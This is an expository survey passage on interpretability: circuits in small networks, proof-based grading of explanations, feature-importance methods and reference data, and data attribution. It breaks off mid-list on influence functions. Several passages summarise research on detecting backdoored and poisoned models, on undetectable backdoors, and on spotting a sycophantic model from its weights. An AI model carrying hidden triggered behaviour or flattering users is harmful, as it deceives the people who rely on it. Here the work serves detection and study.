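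Patterns can mislead, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's calculation and measured how the loss changed, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten sine and cosine directions from the neurons' output and kept the rest, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

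The results are strong evidence that the network uses the circle to compute its answers, but they don't describe the network completely. A formula with only the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the answer scores and had a lower loss on modular addition than the network itself. The remaining variation slightly harms the network's performance, but predicting the network's exact confidence in an answer would require explaining it too.

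### What the researchers already knew

All of this evidence came from the finished weights and from running the finished network on all possible pairs, without using its training history. Nanda and colleagues separately used checkpoints to study a delayed improvement known as grokking. The network had memorised its training examples early on but began to answer new pairs correctly only much later, after around 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers measured how well each checkpoint did with only the five frequencies they had already identified in the final network, and found that the circular mechanism had been forming well before the improvement became visible.

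Knowledge of the task was much more important. The researchers had set the task themselves, so they knew that the network added modulo 113 and had a reason to look for something that repeats every 113 steps. Without that knowledge, they would have had little reason to choose a Fourier transform over the many other ways to transform a matrix.

Later work on multiplication shows how much can depend on the choice of transform. When researchers applied the same Fourier transform to networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime, nearly all frequencies appeared to matter, and the algorithm looked messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the transform. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each nonzero number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7, for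 example, the powers of 3, starting with the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so 2 has the logarithm 2 and 6 has the logarithm 3. These logarithms add up to 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups.

The weights contained the simple algorithm all along, so this can count as a success for studying the weights. But someone given the weights without a description of the task would have had little reason to try the second transform, and might well have concluded that the network had no simple explanation. Nobody can state a language model's task as exactly as "multiply modulo 7". The success is also limited to particular networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that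 changing the training settings can lead to a different circuit for the same addition task.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An ablation can show that a part matters without showing how much of the network an explanation has captured. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this by using the explanation to prove that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. The measures are the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees.

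The addition network shows why a proof's length is informative. Running the network on all 12,769 pairs would prove how accurate it is, but this takes no understanding. If someone could show that its output depends only on the remainder of a + b, checking one pair for each of the 113 remainders would be enough. A real network only approximately follows this rule, so the proof must also bound how much the deviations could lower accuracy, assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

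Gross and colleagues tried this on the simpler task of finding the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed and averaged 99.92% accuracy. They explain the networks' behaviour through attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions of its input in proportions it calculates for each input. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The network then copies the number that received the most attention, which is normally the maximum.

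From this account the researchers built 102 proof strategies. In each, a computer program takes the weights and calculates a figure that the true accuracy can't fall below. The number of arithmetic operations stands for the length of the proof. The researchers also counted the "unexplained dimensions", the free numbers that someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation's assumptions were true. Some of the averages over the 151 networks:

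| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Check each path through the network separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention weights | 67.5% | 2²² (about 4 million) | 2¹² |

The proof in the first row treats the model as a black box, so it covers 64 scores for each of 64⁴ possible sequences, or 2³⁰ separate facts. The second proof is about four million times shorter, mostly because the program has far fewer cases to check. If a network of this form is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. The third proof is another sixteen times shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees drops to 70% for networks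 that are almost always right.

Some of that drop comes from parts of the network that the researchers did not understand. For example, they couldn't find a way to check the copying step with less computation and had to multiply out its matrices in full. Another part comes from worst-case assumptions. The attention weights are the product of several matrices, and this product follows a very simple pattern in which attention rises steadily with the size of the number and depends on little else. Each matrix also comes close to a simple pattern, with small deviations. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the deviations adding up in the most damaging way, which makes the guarantee worthless. They don't add up that way in the actual networks, but Gross and colleagues could not say why, and they suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. That would be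 a problem for large models, which multiply many more matrices.

The method also needs a precise statement of what the model should do, which is easy to write for a task like finding a maximum but very hard for one like giving sensible legal advice. The researchers acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. They used the proofs to evaluate an explanation they already had.

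### Three accounts of the same networks

Grading proved useful when researchers disagreed about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out both in turn. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group, and they call combining two of its members multiplication. Addition modulo 113 gives another group.

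Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the circle account to such groups. They proposed that the network represents each permutation by a matrix instead of a point on a circle, and that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. The network multiplies the matrices of its two inputs and compares the result with the matrix of every possible answer.

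In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and found a different algorithm. They claimed to have completely reverse-engineered the networks. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a particular set of permutations, such as the 24 that move the first object to the third place. The neuron is almost inactive when the correct answer is in that set, and otherwise it is active and favours the answers outside the set. With enough neurons, the network finds the answer by elimination.

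Both teams had looked at the weights and had evidence for their accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects and found that all of them had the properties each team had described. Neither account explained how the neurons fit together. In the main case, Wu and colleagues found five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space that the permutations shuffle among themselves. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of these points, 25 in all. If a network follows this scheme exactly, symmetry makes all 14,400 input pairs equivalent, so a program can check the idealised network by running it once.

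Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into proofs of the networks' accuracy. Running every input took 2.2 seconds on average and confirmed that the networks were 100% accurate. A proof based on the elimination account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account either, which left unexplained the crucial step of how the neurons carry out the multiplication. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the neurons do something like numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up strips. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed close to 0%, and many of these networks turned out to deviate from the scheme, for example by having no neuron for some pairs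 of points. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove an explanation wrong. Stander and colleagues had described something real, and a cleverer translation of their account into a proof might have given a stronger guarantee. But the comparison also shows that ablations and similar experiments can be weak evidence for an explanation, because they can come out the same way whether or not it is true. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by intervening on the network's internals. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network to which the elimination account could not apply, the results pointed in the same direction.

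Two careful teams published different accounts of the algorithm these networks learned, even though the networks had only one hidden layer, the task had an exact mathematical definition and every weight was available. Each team had overlooked structure that a third team found.

### When several explanations fit

Wu and colleagues could settle much of the dispute because one account was more complete than the others. That may not always be possible. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several explanations can fit one network equally well. The network f₁ from earlier, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, gives a feel for the problem:

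f₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first neuron gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the second gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. One explanation is the count and correction described earlier. Another is that the first neuron is positive when x₁ OR x₂ is on, the second is positive when x₁ AND x₂ are on, and the output means "OR but not AND", with anything above ½ counting as yes.

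An experimenter might try to decide between the counting and logical explanations by giving a neuron a value it normally has on a different input. Suppose both inputs are on and she sets the second neuron to 0. The output becomes 2. The counting explanation predicts 2, the logical one predicts yes, and both are right. The two neurons have six possible combinations of values, and both explanations predict the output correctly for all six.

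For a network with two neurons, one could reasonably argue that the counter and the OR gate are the same calculation at two levels of detail, and that the counter is the better description because it predicts the exact number. The weights fix every number in the calculation, and no one needs a summary of it. People do need a summary of a large network, so it matters there that a researcher who looks for a counter and another who looks for an OR gate can both report success.

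In a 2026 paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. (The paper shares the main title *Position* with the one on the science of training mentioned earlier.) Removing a circuit may change a model's behaviour on some set of prompts, but this doesn't show that the circuit is the only mechanism behind the behaviour, or that removing it would have the same effect on other prompts. Evidence normally narrows the possible explanations to a set that the experiments so far can't tell apart. The paper compares this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

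On this view, the claim "we have fully reverse-engineered the network" is relative to a set of tests. The account of the addition network has passed an unusually demanding set, including a run on every possible input, but it still does not explain the residue.

### Finding the parts and reading them automatically

People did all of this work by hand, and they had to decide for themselves what counts as a part of the network. A neuron is an obvious candidate, but one mechanism may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may serve several mechanisms. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced and Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) developed further, looks for the parts in the weights themselves. It writes the complete list of weights as a sum,

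θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

where each component is a list as long as θ. Many such sums are possible, so the method searches for one in which each component is simple and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Ideally each component is then a single mechanism, which one can delete without consequences on inputs that don't call for it. Working out which components an input needs means running the network on inputs, so the method depends on reference data as well as on the weights. The early tests used small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance, which is a sensible place to start but says little about networks whose mechanisms nobody knows.

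A more radical idea is to have one network read another. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model with three billion weights to read the raw weights of tiny transformers, which had about 2,000 weights each. The first goal was to predict a tiny network's output, but the language model couldn't do this in one go. On one part of the calculation, its score stalled at 45%, exactly what a model could get by ignoring the relevant weights and relying on a shortcut. When ordinary code handled the sequence of steps and the language model did only the individual multiplications, it reached 99% on new networks.

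Kabra and colleagues then trained a version to answer questions about unusual patterns in the weights, and tested whether its answers would expose backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Its training included networks with harmless faults but none with backdoors. Given a random pair of networks, one with a backdoor and one without, it rated the one with the backdoor as more suspicious 93% of the time for a standard type of backdoor, and 81% of the time for a mixture that included types designed to leave fainter traces. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If ten in a thousand networks had a standard backdoor, an auditor using that setting would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 200 clean networks. The model picks up statistical traces of a backdoor but does not identify what the backdoor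 does.

General-purpose language models can do some of this with no special training. Takehi and colleagues (2026) at MIT gave Astra the weights of small networks as plain text. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which lists their results, Astra correctly named the language on which each of three small text models had trained, and identified exactly which of their attention components copy earlier text. But in all four attempts, it failed to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with its user). With a tool for inspecting the models' attention, it identified the sycophantic one in all three pairs. Larger networks also seem harder for Astra to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test by Liu and Yang in which Astra could read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

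Goworek and colleagues examined what this kind of reading consists of. They confirmed that Astra could name the game a trained network plays, and that it did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. They then trained networks on games outside the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by standing still. Astra named the game and found all nine mole holes. For an earlier network that had only ever used six of the holes, it found exactly those six. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. Most of what it got right can be read off the first layer, where a person could also see it in a simple heatmap. If nothing appears in a square during training, the weights attached to that square stay near their small initial values, so the first layer keeps a rough map of where things appeared, but the rules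 of the game are harder to find.

In another experiment, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to compare two language models with 190 million weights each, one of which they had poisoned so that it would write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When they added the poison afterwards, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, which is not clearly better than guessing. Astra never found the trigger or described the behaviour.

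Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that a model asked to interpret weights can answer from background knowledge instead. He gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs whose ten classes have a well-known order. Opus named the dataset and correctly noticed that the output weights fall into two groups, which are vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Opus still found the two groups, but it assigned class names in the usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food. Most of these results come from single runs, but the error with the class names points to a real limit, which is that a classifier's weights don't contain the names of its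 outputs. The link between output 2 and "bird" is a convention outside the model, so a reader who has only the weights must guess it or discover it by running the network on pictures.

Such limits may be unavoidable for some purposes. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible inspection of a finished model can detect certain hidden behaviours.

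### Networks written to be understood

Another approach avoids the problem by building networks that people can read from the start. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Opus 5.5 write small transformers in code. They let it test and revise a network but not train it in any way, and told it to prefer weights with a structure that people can understand. On 13 tasks with exact answers, such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs produced networks that got all 2,000 new examples right. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 weights.

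The network for the greatest common divisor shows how readable weights can be. It uses a method that goes back to Euclid, repeatedly replacing a pair of numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. From 18 and 12 it gets 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, and finally 6 and 0, where it stays, giving the answer 6. A block of three neurons carries out each step, and the network repeats the block 1,000 times.

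To test whether such networks are as understandable as they look, Mehta and colleagues asked Opus to describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild it from only the description and the task. For all 13 exact tasks, the rebuilt networks were again 100% accurate. They had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, while networks built without the description had about 2,000 times as many as the originals. The descriptions therefore evidently conveyed something about how the originals work. Size is better evidence of this than accuracy, since a network can sort correctly, for example, without resembling the original.

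The same test gave weaker results for language. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". A 200-word description can convey this design but cannot list all the patterns. Across the four language tasks, the rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and their predictions correlated with the originals' at 0.74, compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description.

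These networks are transparent because Opus was instructed to make them so, and because an algorithm that someone could have written down existed before the weights did. They don't show that ordinary trained networks have an equally short description. Goworek and colleagues' attempt at a task without a known algorithm gives some reason to doubt that they do. When asked to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra produced networks that averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit reaches 82%, and a trained network of the same architecture reaches 97%. Astra could not use its general knowledge of what digits look like to write down what the trained network had learned from its 60,000 examples.

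## Data as the range of inputs that a global explanation covers

A global explanation always covers some particular set of inputs. Someone who had deciphered every weight in a network would still have to choose which inputs to describe. The claim "income matters most to this model" may be true of last year's loan applicants and false of this year's, even if the weights have not changed. The inputs over which an analyst computes or averages an explanation are its reference data, and they can differ from the model's training data.

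According to *Methods Overview*, methods that treat the model as a black box share four steps: they sample data, change it, run the model on the changed data and aggregate the results. The choice of reference data in the first step affects all the later ones. Molnar's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), describes a software package that is built around these steps and leaves the choice of reference data to the user.

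### Four sets of inputs

Training data are convenient to use, but they distort any measure based on error, because a model usually makes smaller errors on them than on new inputs. Suppose every loan application carries a random serial number, and a flexible model has used the numbers to memorise who defaulted. The serial number will look important on the training data, because the model does much worse without it, even though it doesn't help predict defaults on new applications. For this reason, Molnar calls for unseen data when estimating importance from error.

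A test set, which the developers held back from training, solves that problem, but it usually comes from the same source as the training data and so has the same gaps. For example, if every wolf in the archive stands in snow, every wolf in the test set does too.

A regulator will care most about the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. These inputs can change from month to month, and the correct answers for them may never be known. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. It can average the model's predictions over such applicants, but it can't measure the model's error on them.

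The last option is all possible inputs. The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769, and researchers ran every one. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just twenty fragments, and almost all of them are gibberish. Averaging over them equally would reveal almost nothing about how the model handles English. Claims that use "always" or "never", such as that a model never approves a loan for a minor, should cover all possible inputs, but they need a proof or an exhaustive check rather than an average.

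### Three measures on four applicants

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) names partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects and permutation importance as the most popular techniques to date. Each uses the reference data differently, and a small invented model shows how. It predicts how much an applicant can repay each month, in pounds:

repayment = 2 × age + 5 × experience + 40 × max(0, experience − age)

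Experience means years of work. The last term is zero for every real person, since nobody has worked for longer than they have lived. No engineer would write it deliberately, but a flexible model can learn something like it, because no training example corrects its predictions for impossible people. The reference data are four applicants aged 20, 30, 40 and 50, with 0, 10, 20 and 30 years of experience. Their predictions are 40, 110, 180 and 250.

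Partial dependence is the average prediction when the analyst sets one feature to a chosen value for everybody and leaves the other features as they are in the reference data:

PD(v) = [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)] / n

Here v is the chosen value and rᵢ stands for the other features of the ith reference input. For v = 30 years of experience, the analyst sets experience to 30 years for all four applicants, including the 20-year-old, and averages the four predictions.

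Accumulated local effects use the reference data more cautiously. The analyst divides the range of the feature into intervals. Within each interval, she takes only the applicants whose own experience falls there, moves them from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the change in the prediction:

step = average of [f(upper edge, rᵢ) − f(lower edge, rᵢ)]

She then adds up the steps from left to right and shifts the curve so that its average over the reference data is zero. A third curve, the conditional average, is the mean prediction among applicants who really have a given amount of experience.

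| Years of experience | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −75 | 40 |
| 10 | 120 | −25 | 110 |
| 20 | 170 | 25 | 180 |
| 30 | 320 | 75 | 250 |

On the partial dependence curve, the last ten years of experience add £150, while the ten before add £50. The whole difference comes from one impossible person, a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, whom Molnar also uses to illustrate the problem. The accumulated effects rise by £50 for each ten years of experience, which is the true effect for any possible applicant. The conditional average rises by £70 because applicants with more experience are also older, so the curve includes the effect of age too.

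Permutation importance shuffles one feature among the reference inputs and measures how much the average loss grows:

importance = average loss after shuffling − average loss before

The reference data supply the other features, the values to shuffle and the correct answers. If the model's four predictions are exactly right and the loss is the squared error, the importance of experience, averaged over all possible shuffles, is 23,750. Without the last term of the formula, it would be 6,250. When a shuffle gives the 20-year-old 30 years of experience, her predicted repayment rises from £40 to £590, and this combination accounts for about 80% of the importance.

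Even for a linear model, the measured importance of a feature depends on the reference data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's partial dependence is a straight line whose slope is its weight, whatever the reference data. But the feature's expected permutation importance, with squared error, is 2 × weight² × its variance. For experience, this is 2 × 5² × 125 = 6,250. A feature with a large weight therefore has zero permutation importance among people who all have the same value for it.

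When features interact, partial dependence changes with the reference data too. If a feature raises the prediction for half of the reference inputs and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the feature's average curve is flat, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the feature. Molnar recommends plotting a separate curve for each input alongside the average.

### Combinations that never occur

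The impossible 20-year-old is an extreme case of a common problem. When two features are correlated, shuffling one breaks the connection between them, so the analyst tests the model on combinations that are rare or don't exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy to measure its importance means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

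To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1. The first two were strongly correlated, and all other pairs were independent. They trained random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 examples, and repeated the simulation 50 times. Permutation importance ranked the features correctly when none of them were correlated. When the first two were correlated, it ranked them above the other three features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2, in both kinds of model. For linear models, the order stayed correct throughout.

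The trouble therefore arises only when correlated features are combined with a flexible model, and a simpler simulation showed why. The outcome depended only on x₁, while x₂ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with it, so the data lay along a diagonal and left two corners empty. Where there were data, the forest had learned to ignore x₂. In the empty corners, a tree has no nearby examples, so its prediction comes from examples further along the diagonal, which it may reach through splits on either feature. Changing x₂ alone could change the prediction there, and shuffling moves many points into these corners. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions in the corners that varied widely from one trained network to the next.

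Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives to the standard measure. An analyst can shuffle a feature only among otherwise similar inputs, or drop or shuffle the feature and then train a new model. In their simulations, these measures gave the same ranking of features. On real bicycle-hire data, the ranking differed from the standard one. Temperature looked important by the standard measure but quite unimportant once they trained a new forest without useful temperature data.

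The alternatives have drawbacks besides the extra computation. Retraining measures how well the learning algorithm performs without a feature, which is a fact about the algorithm and the data. The bank's March model may rely heavily on a feature that its replacement could easily do without. Conditional shuffling keeps the model fixed, but it can assign zero importance to features that the model uses. Among the four applicants, age determines experience exactly, so shuffling experience among people of the same age changes nothing and its importance is zero. Age also gets zero importance for the same reason, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that the model uses neither feature.

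Researchers are still proposing new methods to address this problem. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that unrestricted shuffling is flawed because of such extrapolation, and propose three replacements. One, like accumulated local effects, restricts the points at which the analyst evaluates the model. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate the extrapolation, but this does not settle what importance should mean for two features that always move together.

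### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right way to treat correlated features depends on what the explanation is for. They discuss Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among the features. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The analyst has to decide how to handle the features not yet revealed.

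Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown features with values from the reference data, regardless of the known features. In a linear model, each feature's credit is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the reference data. Observational Shapley values fill in the unknown features from inputs consistent with the known ones, so a feature also gets credit for what it predicts about the others. Suppose a linear model has weights 1, 2 and 3, and each feature equals 1 in the input and averages 0 in the reference data. The interventional credits are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features are always equal in the data and the first is independent of them, the observational credits are 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

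The observational version can even assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The interventional version gave no importance to body mass index, which they had left out of the model, but the observational version gave it some because it carries information about the features that the model does use. This is false as a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor when, for example, a bank has removed sex from its model but the remaining features still reveal it.

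Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on two tasks to show that each has a purpose. For the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, using data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They then moved each applicant's features to their average values, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. The model used only some of the genes in groups that vary together, whereas a biologist looking for candidates would want to know about the whole group.

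The loan experiment is weaker evidence for interventional values than it appears, because it changed one feature at a time and held the others fixed. Interventional values describe that same operation, so the test strongly favoured them. A real applicant who takes a better-paid job changes her income, her debts and perhaps her address together. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes the related criticism that being true to the model takes the model out of the setting in which people use it, which is unhelpful for assessing its effect on real populations. The paper also disputes Chen and colleagues' view that being true to the model is best for most applications, arguing that this view reflects an unstated preference for studying models over studying their consequences.

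*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still draws this distinction in the same terms, and compares both versions on four prediction tasks based on US census data. For understanding a particular trained model, the interventional version is the natural starting point because it is true to the model, in the sense that it gives no credit to features the model ignores. But it still requires reference data, and when features are correlated, it again includes impossible applicants.

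### One fitted model or the average over refits

How far an analyst can trust a curve or a ranking depends on whether she is asking about one model or about repeated training runs, as with data attribution. In a book chapter, Molnar and colleagues distinguish the partial dependence of one fitted model from the average partial dependence of the models that the same algorithm would fit to fresh samples. Both can differ from the partial dependence of the true relation. The same distinctions apply to permutation importance.

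For a single model, the only uncertainty in the curve comes from the limited number of reference inputs. With more inputs, the interval around the curve shrinks towards zero, which can give false confidence, because a model fitted to another sample might have a noticeably different curve. To capture that variation, the analyst has to refit the model several times.

Molnar and his colleagues used simulations to test confidence intervals for the average over refits. They fitted linear models, decision trees and random forests to data from two known formulas, with 15 refits each time, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true average in 95% of repetitions. When every refit had fresh data, the intervals came very close to 95%. When the refits used overlapping samples from one dataset, as they do in practice, the usual intervals contained the true average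 only 33% to 59% of the time for partial dependence, and 21% to 68% for permutation importance.

These intervals are too narrow because models fitted to overlapping data resemble one another more than independent models would. A simple correction replaces the factor 1/m in the estimated variance, where m is the number of refits, with

1/m + (size of test data) / (size of training data)

This makes the interval about three times as wide with 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data and tested on the rest. Coverage rose to between 80% and 98% for partial dependence and between 59% and 99% for importance. This is a large improvement, but some intervals are still far too narrow. Refitting more often did not help, because it kept shrinking the intervals although the dataset contained no further information.

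Examining a single trained model can lead to a different conclusion than examining several refits. Molnar and colleagues used data on 1,599 wines to train random forests that predict a wine's quality from its chemistry. In one forest, alcohol and sulphates appeared almost equally important. Over 15 refits, alcohol was clearly more important, and the intervals for the two did not overlap. The curve relating alcohol to predicted quality was also much less certain at very low and very high strengths than it appeared from the single forest.

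The near tie is still the right answer for someone auditing that one forest. A chemist who wants to learn about wine needs the average over refits, and must also assume that the models aren't all wrong in the same way, because refitting can't reveal an error that every refit shares.

### Units whose meaning depends on the text

Reference data matter just as much to researchers who look inside a network. A common way to find out what a neuron does is to run the network over a large collection of text and look for what the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. In 2021, researchers who tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, described an "interpretability illusion": a neuron, or a combination of neurons, could appear to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex.

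"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examines why a neuron can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something more complex. It traces this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the text used, since common collections cover only narrow slices of the sentences that English allows. For example, a neuron might respond to both song titles and the names of laws. The sentences that activate it most would all be about songs in a collection of music journalism, and about laws in a collection of court judgments. Two researchers using different collections could each report a clear but incomplete pattern. The paper recommends testing any such hypothesis on several datasets.

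Newer methods, which look for features spread over many neurons, also depend on the choice of text. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that learns, from the first network's activations on some collection of text, to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few features. Suppose the model represents two properties by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both properties occur together, with equal strength, in every sentence of the collection. The activation is then always (1, 1). Two separate features can reproduce it at a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, but a single merged feature along the diagonal needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the merged feature. If the collection also contained sentences with just one of the properties, the merged feature could no longer reproduce every activation, and the method would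 have to distinguish the two properties, even though the model's weights were the same.

Experiments that intervene on a network have a similar weakness when researchers report only the average effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note whose writer had met the problem twice, warns that the choice of dataset can make a false hypothesis look true. Suppose removing a component raises the right answer's score by 2 on one kind of prompt and lowers it by 3 on another. If 60% of prompts are the first kind, the average effect is zero and the component seems irrelevant. At 80% the average is +1, and at 40% it is −1. A researcher who looks at the effect on each prompt will see the two groups immediately.

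### A rule that no reference input triggers

The strictest test of a global explanation is whether it captures a rule that applies only outside the reference data. Suppose the bank's application form includes a branch number, and the branches in the reference data run from 1 to 40. The model approves the loan if the branch number is 99 and otherwise ignores the number.

Shuffling the branch numbers only rearranges values between 1 and 40, so every prediction stays the same and the permutation importance is exactly zero. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects are flat over the observed range. Shapley values based on these data are also zero for the branch number. Methods that examine how the prediction responds to small changes do no better. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model has a threshold far from the observed data, the response will be weak at every observed point, even if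 crossing it changes the prediction greatly.

The rule about applicants with more experience than years of life was easier to find. Its trigger was an impossible combination of values, but each value occurred somewhere in the data, so shuffling could combine them by chance. Molnar makes the same point about a function with an extra term that is active only where there are no data. The partial dependence plot shows a change in the function's shape that would have gone unnoticed without extrapolation. Such results distort an analysis of how the model treats real applicants, but they are a clue for someone looking for hidden behaviour. Shuffling is a haphazard way to search for that behaviour, though, and cannot produce a value that the data don't contain.

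An importance of zero is correct for the reference data, because the rule affected none of those predictions, but it would be false to say that the branch number doesn't matter to the model. More data of the same kind may not help. If one application in a million carried the number 99, a sample of 10,000 would have a 99% chance of containing none, and even a sample that included one would dilute its effect to almost nothing. A fraudster who learned about the rule could quickly make the number common.

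The weights contain the rule no matter which applications the analyst collects. In a model this simple, she could read the rule from the weights without having seen an application from branch 99, but she would need the bank's records to find out whether anyone has ever sent one.

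## Training data as a cause of what the model learned

The bank's records might also show where the rule about branch 99 came from. Suppose the training archive contained thirty test entries that staff had typed in under a made-up branch number and marked as repaid. These entries could plausibly have caused the rule. To test this, the bank could delete them, train the model again and see whether the rule disappears. Data attribution is an attempt to predict the results of such experiments without running them all.

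### Two questions about one example

Let m be some measured behaviour of the model, such as the risk it predicts for one applicant. For a training example z and a seed s, the effect of z is

effect = m(A(D, s)) − m(A(D without z, s))

Suppose the bank measures the example's effect for five seeds and finds that it changes the applicant's predicted risk by +4, −4, +1, −1 and 0 percentage points. The average effect across the five models is zero. But if the bank is using the model with the first seed, the example raised the applicant's predicted risk by four points. A data scientist choosing next month's training data needs the average, while the applicant would want to know about the four-point increase.

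Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers often confuse questions about a single trained model with questions about the average over random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that a perfect method for single models would also give the average, since one could apply it to many seeds, but one can't recover the results for single models from the average.

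The effect of training data also depends on how the data is changed. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, slightly changing its weight, and replacing the whole mixture of sources. They warn that an estimate of the effect of one of these changes doesn't justify a claim about another.

### The influence function

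The standard tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. It estimates how a trained model's weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more.

1. Training that has fully converged ends at weights θ* where the average loss L has no slope, so ∇L(θ*) = 0.
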